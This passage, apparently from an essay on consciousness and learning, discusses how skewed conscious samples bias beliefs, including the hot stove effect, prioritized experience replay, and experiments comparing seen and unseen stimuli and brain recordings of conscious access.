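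A thought with a tiny chance of becoming conscious is almost as hard to correct for as one with no chance. Under the rule of Drousiotis and colleagues, if β is 10 and a thought scores one point below its only rival, it becomes conscious about once in 22,000 contests. When it did, the learner would have to count it about 22,000 times, so her estimate would depend heavily on whether this had happened yet. In practice, correction therefore works best when the selection is mild.

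### When the estimate changes the sample

So far the student's beliefs have not affected the selection. But someone who expects trouble may well notice more of it. This would be feedback, because a belief formed from conscious contents would change the unconscious process that selects the next contents.

Suppose that a bad event is 1 + 10*q* times as likely as any other event to reach access, where *q* is her current estimate of how often things go badly. Things still go badly 10 per cent of the time. Each month she replaces her estimate with the proportion of bad events in that month's conscious sample, which is

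0.1(1 + 10*q*) / [0.1(1 + 10*q*) + 0.9] = (0.1 + *q*)/(1 + *q*).

She starts with the correct estimate, 10 per cent, which makes bad events twice as likely to reach her. By the end of the first month her estimate is 18 per cent. That raises the factor to 2.8, and her next three estimates are 24, 27 and 29 per cent. The estimate stops changing when the new estimate equals the old one, which happens when *q*² = 0.1, at about 32 per cent.

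Her estimate settles at 32 per cent whether she begins by expecting nothing bad ever to happen or by expecting things to go badly most of the time. The loop makes her error stable rather than ever larger. When her estimate is near 32 per cent, the remaining gap roughly halves each month. If a run of good luck or a reassuring friend brought her estimate down to 15 per cent, it would be back above 25 within two months, and she would have what looked like fresh evidence for the higher figure.

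Suppose that an unconscious process counts everything that happens, and that this count governs how relaxed she is with people. The share of bad events in the count stays at 10 per cent throughout. Her conscious sample would still be skewed, since even at *q* = 0.1 it contains 18 per cent bad events, but the skew would affect only what she said about her life. If her behaviour follows the conscious sample instead, it will drift with her estimate.

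A learner who knew the formula could also correct for the skew. Each month she would divide the number of bad events she noticed by 1 + 10*q* and get 10 per cent. But she would have to know how her own expectations affect what she notices, which is harder than knowing that bad events stand out.

### The hot stove effect

People and organisations often seem reluctant to take risks or try new things. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) explored an explanation they called the hot stove effect, as an alternative to the common one that people and organisations dislike risk. Someone who burns a hand on a stove may never touch one again, and so never find out that most stoves are cold most of the time.

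Suppose that an activity pays +1 or −1 with equal probability, so it is worth 0 on average. People try it once. If the result is bad they give up, and if it is good they try it once more. Half of them stop with an average of −1. A quarter get two good results and an average of +1, and a quarter get one of each and an average of 0. The mean of their estimates is

½(−1) + ¼(+1) + ¼(0) = −0.25.

Four typical people here would make six attempts between them, three good and three bad, so the pooled results are fair. The error arises because the people who were unlucky at first stop before they can find that out, while half of those who were lucky at first discover their mistake on the second try. A person can therefore learn from a skewed sample even if she is conscious of everything that happens to her, because she uses her results so far to decide what to do next.

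Few people avoid something entirely after one bad experience. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that their estimates are still biased downward if they merely do it less. In his example, the payoffs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each learner takes two samples, then ten more if the average of those two is positive but only one more if it is negative. Learners' estimates, each the average of all the samples that learner took, have a mean of −0.141, and 58.7 per cent of them are below zero.

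This happens because later samples dilute a good start much more than a bad one. If the first two results average +1, ten more bring the expected final average down to 2/12, or about 0.17. If they average −1, one more raises the expected average only to −2/3. The bias is proportional to the spread of the payoffs, so it is largest for activities whose results vary most. It disappears as the number of samples becomes large.

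Denrell also considers a more sophisticated, Bayesian learner, who starts with a correct idea of how good such activities usually are and takes the size of her sample into account. Bayesian learners are right on average, but he proves that when the payoffs and the starting beliefs both follow bell curves, most of them still end up with an estimate below the average for activities of that kind. A minority with higher estimates balances this out. So finding that most people in a group are too pessimistic doesn't by itself show that any of them reasoned badly.

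The bias goes the other way if a bad start leads people to take more samples. If the student avoids her colleague after their awkward conversation, her low opinion of how they get on will probably last, but seeking him out gives her new evidence, and by Denrell's theorem people who do this will on average end up with a slightly too favourable opinion. Brooding on the conversation, even forty times, neither stops her from getting new evidence nor provides any, so it can mislead her further only if some part of her learning counts each recollection as a new event.

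*The road not taken* adds that the effect can occur even when none of the options is good. In its example, someone chooses between the horrible coffee from the department's machine and the somewhat less awful coffee from a supermarket down the road. Even if they want only to avoid the worse coffee, they can stop sampling one of the two too early. The paper also cites evidence that negative impressions spread to similar things more readily than positive ones, so one bad meeting with a member of a minority group might put someone off meeting other members.

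Evidence that this happens in people is mixed. Denrell thinks the experimental support for individuals is good, and mentions researchers who use the effect to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. That explanation is plausible because someone who trusts a stranger finds out whether the trust was justified, while someone who refuses usually doesn't. However, *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* describes earlier research as inconclusive, because some studies found an important effect and others a weak one.

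Showing people what they would have got from the option they didn't choose tests the explanation directly. If missing information causes the error, this should remove it. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, people adapted more slowly when an option they might have given up on got better than when an option got worse. In the second period of the task, they chose the better option 44 per cent of the time after an improvement and 67 per cent after a decline. When they could see both payoffs, the figures were 52 and 64 per cent. The gap shrank but didn't disappear, so the hot stove effect can explain at most part of the slower adaptation.

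### Why people rarely correct for selection

The psychologist Klaus Fiedler gives a more general account in *Beware of samples! A cognitive-ecological sampling approach to judgment biases* (2000). People can't directly observe most of what they want to know, such as how dangerous a road is or how competent a colleague is. They have to infer it from samples they draw from the world or from memory. These samples tend to be systematically biased, because people see more of what is near them, what stands out and what they are already paying attention to.

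Fiedler's main claim is that people lack the ability to understand how their samples arose and to control for it, so the bias passes into their judgements. Someone could therefore summarise her evidence accurately and still be wrong. On this view, many apparent errors of reasoning are failures to ask where the evidence came from.

Fiedler calls this failure metacognitive myopia. *Metacognitive myopia in a novel paradigm*, by Scholten, Fiedler and Hütter, describes people as highly sensitive to complex samples but poor at monitoring and controlling how they use them. The student may be very good at telling whether 36 or 30 per cent of the events she remembers were bad, but never wonder why she remembers those events and not others.

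People can also create the skew themselves. In *The impact of distribution properties on sampling behavior*, participants took 10 or 20 samples from a set of numbers and then estimated its mean. When the distribution was lopsided, they sampled too many of the rare numbers, which moved the average of what they saw away from the true mean. Those who took 20 samples made smaller errors than those who took 10. More evidence also helps with the hot stove effect, but it doesn't help the student whose chances of noticing each kind of event never change.

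If Fiedler is right, deliberate judgement will often fail to correct for the selection. His claim doesn't settle whether unconscious learning has the same weakness, because a process that counted everything would have no selection to correct for.

### When a skewed sample is better

A skewed sample is sometimes more useful than a fair one. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, 2018) gives the example of someone invited to play Russian roulette with a six-shot revolver, who decides by imagining a few possible outcomes. She has a five in six chance of a small thrill, with a utility of 1, and a one in six chance of dying, with a utility of minus a billion.

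If she imagines outcomes in proportion to their real probabilities and stops after one, it will most likely be the thrill, and she will play. She would have to imagine 51 outcomes to be 99.99 per cent sure of declining. If a disaster had a one in a million chance, she would miss it about half the time even after imagining 700,000 outcomes. People deciding whether to wear a motorcycle helmet don't have time to imagine that many.

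Lieder and colleagues therefore propose that people imagine an outcome with a probability proportional to

*p*(*o*) × |*u*(*o*) − *ū*|,

where *p*(*o*) is how likely the outcome is, *u*(*o*) is how good or bad it would be, and *ū* is the average result of similar decisions in the past. Very good and very bad outcomes come to mind more often than they should. To compensate, the person gives each imagined outcome a weight of 1/|*u*(*o*) − *ū*|, which is inverse-probability weighting again. Death is now almost certain to be the first thing she imagines, and one sample is enough.

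The correction is only partial when there are few samples. After imagining one death, she values the game at minus a billion, about six times the true expected loss, but she still makes the right decision. Lieder and colleagues accept this exaggeration because a fair sample of the same size would give estimates that vary enormously and, in this case, would usually lead to the wrong decision. A skewed sample can therefore help someone decide well even if it makes her misjudge how likely things are.

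They tested the second half of this by asking 100 people how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, and how extreme each event was. The 78 people who passed the attention checks overestimated extreme events more (a rank correlation of 0.46 across 37 events). They overestimated murder by a factor of 159 and suicide by a factor of 9, but underestimated the number of people who moved home by 52 per cent.

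Murder is also far rarer than moving home, so people who guessed too close to the middle would produce a similar pattern. Lieder and colleagues partly answer this by citing experiments by Ludvig and Madan in which people remembered extreme outcomes more often than equally frequent moderate ones. But people's memory for extremes doesn't always decide their choices. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* found that people who learned from experience gave extreme outcomes too much weight but rare outcomes too little, and the effect of rarity was considerably larger. A small sample often contains no rare events, and people can't give extra weight to an extreme event they haven't seen.

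Computer scientists use deliberate skew in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. Many such programs store their experiences and learn from them again later, a technique called experience replay. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, had the program replay surprising experiences more often. They measured surprise by the difference between what the program had predicted and what its next estimate implied. If experience *i* has priority *p*ᵢ, its chance of replay is

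*P*(*i*) = *p*ᵢ^α / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^α,

where α sets how strong the preference is. At α = 0 every experience has the same chance.

Always replaying the most surprising experience had drawbacks. The program updated an experience's priority only when it replayed it, so an experience that was unsurprising at first might never be replayed. The program also concentrated on a small set of experiences and was sensitive to random noise. The formula avoids these problems by giving every experience some chance of being replayed. New experiences start with the highest priority so that the program replays each of them at least once.

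Replaying surprising experiences more often changes what the program learns, as it did for the student, so Schaul and colleagues multiply each update by a weight

*w*ᵢ = (1/(*N* × *P*(*i*)))^*b*,

where *N* is the number of stored experiences. At *b* = 1 the weight corrects for the selection completely. They let *b* rise to 1 only by the end of training, because they expected a small bias to do little harm while everything else was still changing. *Directly Attention Loss Adjusted Prioritized Experience Replay* (2023) uses the same correction and also increases it over time.

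The method improved DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games, on 41 of 49 games. DQN's median score rose from 48 to 106 per cent, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 100. The method also made a better version of DQN learn about twice as fast. A skewed sample can therefore help a learner, but this program had two advantages that people may lack. It kept its experiences in a store whether or not it had replayed them recently, and it selected each one with a probability it had calculated itself.

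Skewed selection can help even without the correction. Schaul and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits after removing 99 per cent of the examples of 0 to 4, then tested it on a balanced set. When they selected examples by how badly the network had done on them, without weights to correct for the skew, it did better than when they selected evenly, and nearly as well as when they told it which digits were under-represented. The network kept making mistakes on the rare digits, so it saw them more often, which partly made up for the imbalance in the training set. Similarly, someone who had led a very sheltered life might get a more accurate view of the world by dwelling on the few bad things that had happened to her.

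Selection of this kind may not need conscious access. Schaul and colleagues cite studies in which the hippocampus of rodents appeared to replay sequences of past experience during rest or sleep, and to replay rewarded and surprising ones more often. If this replay contributes to learning, a brain can learn from a skewed sample of its experiences while the animal is asleep.

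## Experiments that compare seen and unseen stimuli

A skewed conscious sample does less harm if the brain also learns from what never reaches conscious access. Psychologists test this by comparing what people can do with the same information when they see it and when they don't. In a typical experiment, a digit appears very briefly between masking patterns, and a second digit follows in plain view. People press one button if the second digit is larger than 5 and another if it is smaller. If they respond faster when the hidden digit would have called for the same button, the brain must have registered it. This effect is called priming.

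Hidden stimuli can still affect people about 15 minutes later. In *Subliminal Visual Priming*, Bar and Biederman (1998) flashed masked pictures of objects so briefly that people could name only 13.5 per cent of them. When people chose from a set of answers for the objects they had not identified, they did no better than chance. When the pictures appeared again about 15 minutes later, people named 34.5 per cent. A picture of a different-looking object with the same name did not help, so people probably retained a trace of the object's shape rather than its meaning.

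Masks hide a stimulus for a fraction of a second, while continuous flash suppression can hide a whole sentence for up to two seconds. As Sklar and colleagues (2012) explain, one eye sees the sentence while the other sees rapidly changing patterns, which dominate awareness until the sentence becomes visible.

### Checking that people saw nothing

The simplest test of awareness is to ask people what they saw. Many experimenters use the Perceptual Awareness Scale, whose four levels start with "no experience" and "brief glimpse". But a cautious person may report "no experience" for the same faint impression that someone else would rate a "brief glimpse".

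The alternative is forced choice, in which people must answer a question about the hidden stimulus even if they feel they are guessing. If there are two possible answers and people are right only half the time, experimenters usually conclude that they did not see the stimulus. But people also score badly when they lose interest in a task that seems impossible, or when the question is too hard. For example, someone who glimpsed a pair of eyes might still be unable to say whether the face was a man's or a woman's.

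Thirty-two researchers with very different views of what the mind can do without awareness tried to agree on methods in *Studying unconscious processing* (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025). They recommend using both tests, on every trial if possible. The tests can conflict, as in blindsight. People who guess well but report seeing nothing either saw something and were too cautious to say so, or guessed using information they weren't aware of. The group concedes that nobody can currently tell which. Phillips replies in *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science* that researchers would still disagree even if they all adopted the recommendations, because the dispute is partly about what consciousness is.

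That dispute matters less for access, but the practical problem remains, because a person may have had access to something she didn't report.

### How an awareness test can mislead

Awareness tests are often much less sensitive than the priming tests they accompany, as Miguel Vadillo and colleagues pointed out in 2016. In a more recent reanalysis of 12 studies, cited by Stockart and colleagues, participants did an average of 335 trials to measure priming but only 82 to measure awareness.

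Suppose that 20 people each do 335 priming trials. They respond 10 milliseconds faster on average when a hidden digit matches the visible one than when it clashes, and their reaction times vary by about 100 milliseconds from trial to trial. If the effect is the same size in everyone, the average difference will be about four times its standard error (the amount it typically varies by chance), which is strong evidence of priming. But an experimenter who used a person's speed on a single trial to guess whether the hidden digit had matched would be right only 52 per cent of the time.

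Now suppose the same people can see just enough of the digit to be right 52 per cent of the time in a forced choice. With 82 trials each, their average will be only about 1.6 standard errors above chance, and the experimenter will probably report that they saw nothing. The hidden digit has an equally weak influence on both tasks, but only one task has enough trials to detect it.

Several teams have compared priming with forced choices directly, using people's reaction times to guess what the hidden stimulus was. According to Stockart and colleagues, most of these comparisons found no sign that the priming contained more information than the forced choices. The priming may therefore have been conscious, or turning reaction times into guesses may have lost too much information to reveal a difference.

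In 2017, David Shanks raised a different objection, to the common practice of dropping participants who do well on the awareness test. Suppose half of 200 people see nothing of the digit and get 50 per cent right on average, while the other half see a little and average 60 per cent. Only those who see a little show priming, of 20 milliseconds. The experimenter gives everyone 80 forced-choice trials and drops anyone who gets 48 or more right, which is significantly better than guessing.

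| | Tested | Kept | Priming among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| See nothing | 100 | 95 | 0 ms |
| See a little | 100 | 45 | 20 ms |
| Everyone | 200 | 140 | 6.4 ms |

The experimenter would find priming of 6.4 milliseconds in people who had apparently seen nothing, although there was no unconscious priming. The 45 people wrongly classed as unaware had been unlucky on the test. They averaged about 55 per cent, but would average 60 if they took it again. This is called regression to the mean, and it is hard to avoid here because awareness tests are often unreliable. Stockart and colleagues think every study that selects people in this way should explain why its results don't depend on such errors.

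Sorting trials by what people say they saw has the same weakness. In Van den Bussche and colleagues' experiment, unseen colour words slowed students about 24 per cent as much as words they were certain they had seen. If unseen words had no effect, the students must have seen the word clearly on about 24 per cent of the "unseen" trials. That seems too many for misclassification to be the whole explanation, although faint glimpses on a larger number of trials could have had the same effect.

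Masking experiments can give good reason to think that some unconscious priming exists, even without proof that people saw nothing. In some of these experiments, lengthening the interval between the stimulus and the mask strengthens priming but makes the stimulus harder to see. If conscious perception were producing the priming, priming should weaken as the stimulus becomes harder to see. Stockart and colleagues point out that this method has so far worked mainly for simple stimuli and low-level processing. It therefore provides little evidence about whether calculation or learning can happen unconsciously.

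### Using one result to get another

Sackur and Dehaene's finding that people cannot chain two operations on an unseen digit fits workspace theories well, because in those theories the workspace passes results from one specialised process to another. *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations* (2009) also reports that chaining is difficult even when people can see the digit. Suppose someone sees a 4 and has to add 2, then say whether the result is larger than 5. The answer is yes, but the comparison starts before the addition has finished and at first uses the 4 instead of the 6. Sackur and Dehaene conclude that chaining is slow, effortful and dependent on conscious control.

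*How Awareness Changes the Relative Weights of Evidence During Human Decision-Making*, by Floris de Lange and colleagues (2011), comes closer to answering the objection that unseen stimuli are too weak, because it measured how strongly they affected people automatically.

Sixteen people watched five arrows in quick succession and judged whether more of them pointed left or right. Each arrow appeared for 17 milliseconds, followed by either a strong mask that hid it well or a weak one that hardly hid it. In a separate test, people said how many arrows pointed in a given direction. They were right 73 per cent of the time with the weak mask and 31 per cent with the strong one, compared with about 17 per cent for guessing. The strongly masked arrows were therefore hard to see, but not invisible to everyone.

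People judged the overall direction correctly on 81 per cent of trials with visible arrows and 60 per cent with hidden ones, so they could add up some of the hidden evidence. The fifth visible arrow counted for less if the first four had pointed mostly one way, whereas the fifth hidden arrow counted the same whatever had come before. In a *Correction* (2013), de Lange and colleagues revised another of their results, that later visible arrows had more influence than earlier ones. This trend was significant for visible arrows (p = 0.002) but not for hidden ones (p = 0.19), and the two trends differed significantly.

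In another 16 people, a single hidden arrow produced a priming effect of 55 milliseconds, compared with 50 for a visible one, so the masks had not weakened the arrows' immediate effect. This check makes the experiment better than most, but a hidden arrow's signal could start out as strong and still fade sooner. De Lange and colleagues favour a simple explanation in which the same process adds up both kinds of arrow. On this account, hidden arrows supply so little evidence that the total rarely reaches the level needed for a decision, so there is no reason to discount the fifth arrow. If they are right, people would weigh barely visible and clearly visible evidence differently even if awareness had no effect of its own.

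### Learning which actions pay

The experiments most relevant to a person trying to adapt to her situation are about instrumental learning, in which people learn what to do from rewards and punishments. In *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* (Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues, 2008), experimenters showed 20 people masked symbols for 33 or 50 milliseconds and had them choose between a safe response and a risky one. Depending on the symbol, the risky response won a pound, lost a pound or made no difference. Because the participants couldn't see the symbols, the experimenters told them to follow their intuition.

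By the end, people were choosing correctly 63 per cent of the time and had won £7.50 on average. When they later saw the symbols unmasked, they preferred the ones that had won them money. But when the experimenters flashed two masked symbols and asked whether they differed, people were right only 48 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

Pessiglione and colleagues modelled the learning with a standard rule,

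*Q* ← *Q* + α(*r* − *Q*).

Here *Q* is the learner's current estimate of what the risky response is worth after a given symbol, *r* is the payoff she gets, and α sets how much each surprise changes the estimate. If α is 0.1 and the estimate starts at 0, a win of £1 raises it to 10p and a second win raises it to 19p. The learner has to keep only a running estimate. She doesn't need to remember past trials or understand how the game works, so unconscious learning could plausibly follow this rule.

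However, awareness may have contributed to the winnings. Pessiglione and colleagues excluded two more people who could describe parts of the symbols, did better than chance on the awareness test and won unusually large amounts. Among the remaining 20, the correlation between awareness scores and winnings was 0.26. This was not significant, but a correlation in a sample that small has to be about 0.44 to reach significance, so the analysis could have missed a modest contribution from awareness.

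Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, repeated the task with changes meant to make it more sensitive. They also ran a second experiment using continuous flash suppression, so that the hidden stimulus could still be present when the reward arrived, and they replaced money with a reward that was pleasant in itself. People failed to learn in both experiments, and the statistics supported an absence of learning rather than just a failure to detect it. Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2023) then tried to replicate the original study, following a plan registered in advance. FORRT's atlas of replications lists the attempt as failed and quotes its finding of "evidence for absence of unconscious learning".

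Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, did find learning from hidden symbols, but only when people were attending to the place where the symbol appeared. If so, some of the failures to find such learning might be due to wandering attention. But a registered replication is less open to selective analysis than the studies that reported success, so the evidence now favours Skora and her colleagues.

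If they are right, people may learn little about which actions are rewarded from events that never reach access, which would make a skew in the conscious sample more serious. But the unseen stimuli in these experiments are masked symbols, whereas the student who broods on one awkward conversation saw and heard the other eleven at the time. The experiments cannot show whether she learned from those eleven as they happened, only that she probably would not have learned what to do from signals too faint or brief to notice.

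### Learning to blink

In eyeblink conditioning, a simpler kind of learning, a puff of air to the eye follows one sound but not another, and people gradually begin to blink at the first sound before the puff comes. They hear both sounds clearly but may not notice the relationship between the sound and the puff. In delay conditioning the sound is still playing when the puff arrives, while in trace conditioning the sound ends perhaps a second before the puff.

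Clark and Squire reported in 1998 that people learned in the delay version whether or not they noticed the relationship, but learned in the trace version only if they noticed it. In follow-up work, a distracting task that kept people from noticing the relationship disrupted trace conditioning but not delay conditioning, and telling people about the relationship improved trace conditioning. Perhaps a reflex system can connect two overlapping events on its own, while connecting events across a gap requires something more like conscious memory.

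Clark and Squire's evidence for this distinction comes from groups of no more than seven people, whose awareness they assessed with a questionnaire afterwards. *Conditioning, awareness, and the hippocampus* questions whether such a questionnaire can measure awareness well enough. *Awareness is necessary for differential trace and delay eyeblink conditioning in humans* reports two experiments using the same procedure, in which only people who had noticed the relationship learned, in the delay version as well as the trace version.

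A later experiment used the delay version, which should not have needed awareness, and varied awareness by instruction. Eighty students did two tasks at once, one involving coloured shapes and the other involving tones and air puffs, so they had to attend to both. For 60 of them, one shape always came before the puff. The experimenters told 20 of these students which shape it was, told another 20 only that the tasks were related, and told the rest nothing. By the end, all 20 students in the first group knew about the relationship, as did 16 in the second and 9 in the third. The students told which shape it was blinked selectively at that shape from the start, while those told nothing showed little sign of learning.

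The experimenters assigned the instructions at random, so the instructions caused the difference. This result also bears on feedback, because something people consciously heard changed an anticipatory blink, and the experimenters had excluded blinks that looked deliberate. But telling someone that the blue star comes before the puff both gives her the information and makes her aware of it. No group received the same information without being aware of it, and the studies of plans also lack such a group.

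### Control, arithmetic and decisions

Some of the most surprising claims are that unseen stimuli can trigger self-control or complicated reasoning. Simon van Gaal and colleagues studied tasks in which people had to respond quickly unless a certain signal appeared. When the experimenters masked the signal so that people did not see it, participants still responded more slowly and sometimes did not respond at all. We tend to think of holding back as deliberate, so this finding challenges the view that cognitive control always requires awareness of the signal to exercise it.

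It doesn't show that all of the control was unconscious, because people had heard the instructions and knew what the signal meant. The masked signal may have triggered a response that they had consciously prepared, as a cue does in an implementation intention. It would be far more remarkable if an unconscious process could determine when stopping was a good idea without that preparation.

The evidence for unconscious arithmetic is weaker. In *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, Sklar and colleagues used continuous flash suppression to hide sums and phrases from awareness. They reported that hidden sums such as "9 − 3 − 4 =" made people quicker to name the answer when it appeared in plain view. They also found that nonsensical phrases, such as "I ironed coffee", became visible sooner than sensible ones. These results suggested that people could combine several words or numbers without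 being aware of any of them, which is hard to reconcile with Sackur and Dehaene's findings on chaining.

A later reanalysis of the arithmetic data, which allowed for differences between the target numbers as well as between people, found only weak evidence of priming. The reading results have held up less well. Rabagliati, Moors and Heyman (2020), in *Can Item Effects Explain Away the Evidence for Unconscious Sound Symbolism?*, say that earlier work by Rabagliati and others consistently failed to replicate the effects of word and phrase meaning. There is currently little reason to believe in unconscious arithmetic, though neither finding proves it impossible.

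A related claim, the unconscious thought effect, concerns information that all participants have seen. In experiments associated with Ap Dijksterhuis, people read a long list of facts about several cars or flats. Some then thought about the choice for a few minutes, while others did an unrelated puzzle. Dijksterhuis and colleagues reported that when the choice was complicated, the distracted group picked the best option more often, as though they had kept thinking about it unconsciously.

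The finding that conscious thought can make complicated decisions worse has not held up well. In 2015 Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues ran a replication with 399 people, under the conditions they thought most likely to produce the effect, and found no advantage in distracting people from the decision. Their review of earlier studies found that the positive results came from small samples. Even a reliable advantage would have had another explanation, since people might have formed a good first impression while reading and then spoiled it by thinking too much. De Lange and colleagues do suggest one way conscious thought could make decisions worse. In their task people discounted later visible arrows but weighted hidden ones equally, and some decisions require giving every piece of evidence equal weight.

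### From dependence to feedback

The evidence that awareness matters is strongest for learning which actions are rewarded, where replications are fairly consistent. Chaining mental steps and weighing evidence flexibly may also depend on access, but their failure with unseen stimuli could instead be due to a weak signal. Simple priming and at least some slowing or stopping of a prepared response do not seem to need access.

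These experiments don't prove that conscious access feeds back on unconscious processes. If people can add 2 to a digit and compare the result only when they see the digit, access may be necessary for that calculation. But seeing the digit might still leave every unconscious process unchanged. Awareness and better performance may also have a common cause.

Some studies come closer to testing for feedback, because they first change what people are aware of and then measure unconscious processing. According to Stockart and colleagues, letting people see stimuli clearly can strengthen the effects of the same stimuli when they are later hidden, and some of those effects may not occur at all without the earlier exposure. This could happen because conscious contents retrain unconscious processes, or because the brain learns more from a strong stimulus than from a weak one. To separate these explanations,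 researchers would need a comparison group whose earlier exposure was equally strong but unconscious, which may not be possible.

Conscious instrumental learning did not carry over to hidden cues in the most direct test of whether it does. In *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024) had people learn which visible cues to approach and which to avoid. People learned this reliably but failed to act on it when the same cues were hidden. Höhmann, Jocham and Skora, in *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, extend the claim to habits, which people usually think of as automatic.

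This could mean that conscious learning didn't reach any process that can respond to a hidden cue, which would count against feedback. It could also mean that the learning changed such processes but the hidden cues were too weak to trigger them. Weakness would be a less plausible explanation if the same hidden cues could still prime a simple button press but not guide a choice about reward. We would then need to explain why conscious learning changes how people respond to visible cues but not to hidden ones.

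## Brain recordings, brain stimulation and patients who lose access

If conscious access changes processing elsewhere in the brain, researchers should be able to record the change. Neuronal workspace theory predicts that they will find ignition, an abrupt rise in activity that accompanies access. As Dehaene and Naccache explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, ignition begins about a quarter of a second after the stimulus, sustains itself, and strengthens activity in the sensory circuits that extracted the information. When someone doesn't notice a stimulus, activity stays in specialised circuits and soon dies away.

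The strengthening of the sensory circuits is feedback in the neuroscientist's sense, because signals travel from later stages of processing back to earlier ones. But these signals may only help the brain hold on to the current stimulus. To support the claim that access changes later cognition, researchers would have to show the sensory circuits, or other unconscious processes, responding differently to the next stimulus as a result. Neural feedback also doesn't require consciousness. In 1998 Jean-Michel Hupé and colleagues silenced a motion-sensitive visual area in anaesthetised monkeys by cooling it, and neurons in earlier visual areas became worse at distinguishing a moving figure from its background.

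### Two states at the threshold

In *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021) tested whether ignition is all-or-none. Twenty people listened to French vowels at various strengths in continuous noise while electrodes on their scalps recorded brain activity. In one session they identified each vowel and rated how well they had heard it. In another they heard the same sounds but did unrelated tasks.

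Sergent and colleagues measured how much activity varied from trial to trial, because average activity can't show whether the brain's responses fall into two states. If a faint vowel produces a response of 10 on half the trials and 0 on the rest, the average is 5. The average would also be 5 if every response were 5, but the responses would vary much less. If there are two states, the variation should be greatest near the threshold of hearing, where the same vowel sometimes produces one state and sometimes the other.

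For roughly the first 250 milliseconds, variation stayed flat or rose with the strength of the vowel. After that it peaked near the threshold, and a two-state model explained the data best for most of the period up to 700 milliseconds. When people said they had not heard the vowel, a stronger vowel did not produce more of this late activity. The state of the activity also predicted whether people would report hearing the vowel, although the model was fitted without their reports.

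Van Vugt, Dagnino and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold for conscious report*, recorded from electrodes inside monkeys' brains to see where weak signals were lost. A faint circle appeared for 50 milliseconds on half of the trials. After a delay, the monkeys looked towards where it had been, or towards a grey dot if they had seen nothing. For the faintest circles, activity on missed trials was 46 per cent of the level on detected trials in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and only 14 per cent in V4, a later one. For the easiest circles, activity on missed trials was still 83 per cent of the detected level in V4, but 22 per cent in the prefrontal cortex.

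Activity in V1 and V4 was at least as strong when monkeys missed an easy circle as when they detected a hard one, so it can't have determined their reports by itself. Prefrontal activity separated detected circles from missed ones much more clearly. It was also higher when monkeys reported a circle that wasn't there. In a simulation by van Vugt and colleagues, random fluctuations caused these false alarms by triggering ignition.

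On detected trials, V1 and V4 were also slightly more active between 300 and 500 milliseconds, long after the circle had gone. The simulation produced a similar increase through feedback from frontal and parietal areas to visual ones. The recordings fit that explanation, but the experimenters did not block the feedback in the monkeys to see whether the increase would disappear. Each trial ended with an eye movement, so the recordings don't show whether the extra activity changed how the monkeys processed the next circle.

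### The Cogitate test

The Cogitate Consortium brought together supporters of workspace theory and of integrated information theory, who agreed in advance which results would count against each theory. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions*. Researchers usually test their own theories with their own methods, but here researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data.

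Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The 256 participants saw easily visible pictures of faces, objects, letters and made-up letters for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They watched for two particular targets in each block, so only some kinds of picture mattered to the task. The direction a picture faced never mattered. The team used functional MRI with 120 people, magnetoencephalography (which measures the brain's magnetic fields) with 102, and electrodes inside the brain with 34 epilepsy patients.

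| What the theories made predictions about | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where the brain represents what people see | Mixed. Prefrontal activity distinguished faces from objects, but not one face from another, and gave little or no information about which way a face was turned. | Passed. Activity at the back of the cortex distinguished all the categories, and adding prefrontal activity did not help. |
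| How the brain maintains it | Failed. None of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted response at both the start and the end of a picture. | Passed on the agreed criteria, but information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second. |
| Which areas synchronise | Failed on the planned measure, though an exploratory one gave better results. | Failed. Synchrony between visual areas was brief instead of lasting as long as the picture. |

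The result in the second row is the most serious problem for workspace theory. When a picture disappears, the viewer becomes conscious of a blank screen, so the theory predicts that the workspace will ignite again. Insensitive equipment is unlikely to explain the missing ignition, because prefrontal electrodes responded when the same pictures appeared and visual areas responded when they disappeared. The failure of integrated information theory in the third row is less certain, because only 12 of the electrodes inside the brain were in the earliest visual areas.

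Dehaene has objected that people often mistake his theory for one about the prefrontal cortex alone. The workspace also includes parietal areas, so a poor result in one region doesn't refute the general idea. But he says in Mudrik and colleagues that the workspace should broadcast even fine visual detail if a person attends to it. That makes it hard to explain why so little information about a face's orientation reached the prefrontal cortex, unless people attended to the faces but not to their orientation.

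The Cogitate test provides more evidence about where the brain represents conscious contents than about whether access changes the rest of the mind. Every picture was visible, so the experimenters could not compare seen with unseen pictures, and they did not test whether seeing a picture changed how people processed later ones. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) have published a *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* in monkeys and mice.

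### Awareness or the act of reporting

When people report that they saw something, they also remember it, decide what to say and prepare to press a button. Frontal activity might reflect any of these.

*Neural signatures of visual awareness independent of postperceptual processing* (Cohen, Dembski and colleagues, 2024) reports an attempt to separate awareness from reporting. The researchers flashed faces for about 8 milliseconds, each followed by a mask after a delay of 17 to 83 milliseconds. The 25 participants in the final sample almost never saw the faces at the two shortest delays, saw about half of them at 50 milliseconds, and nearly always saw them at the two longest. In a second condition, participants ignored the faces and pressed a button when a green ring appeared.

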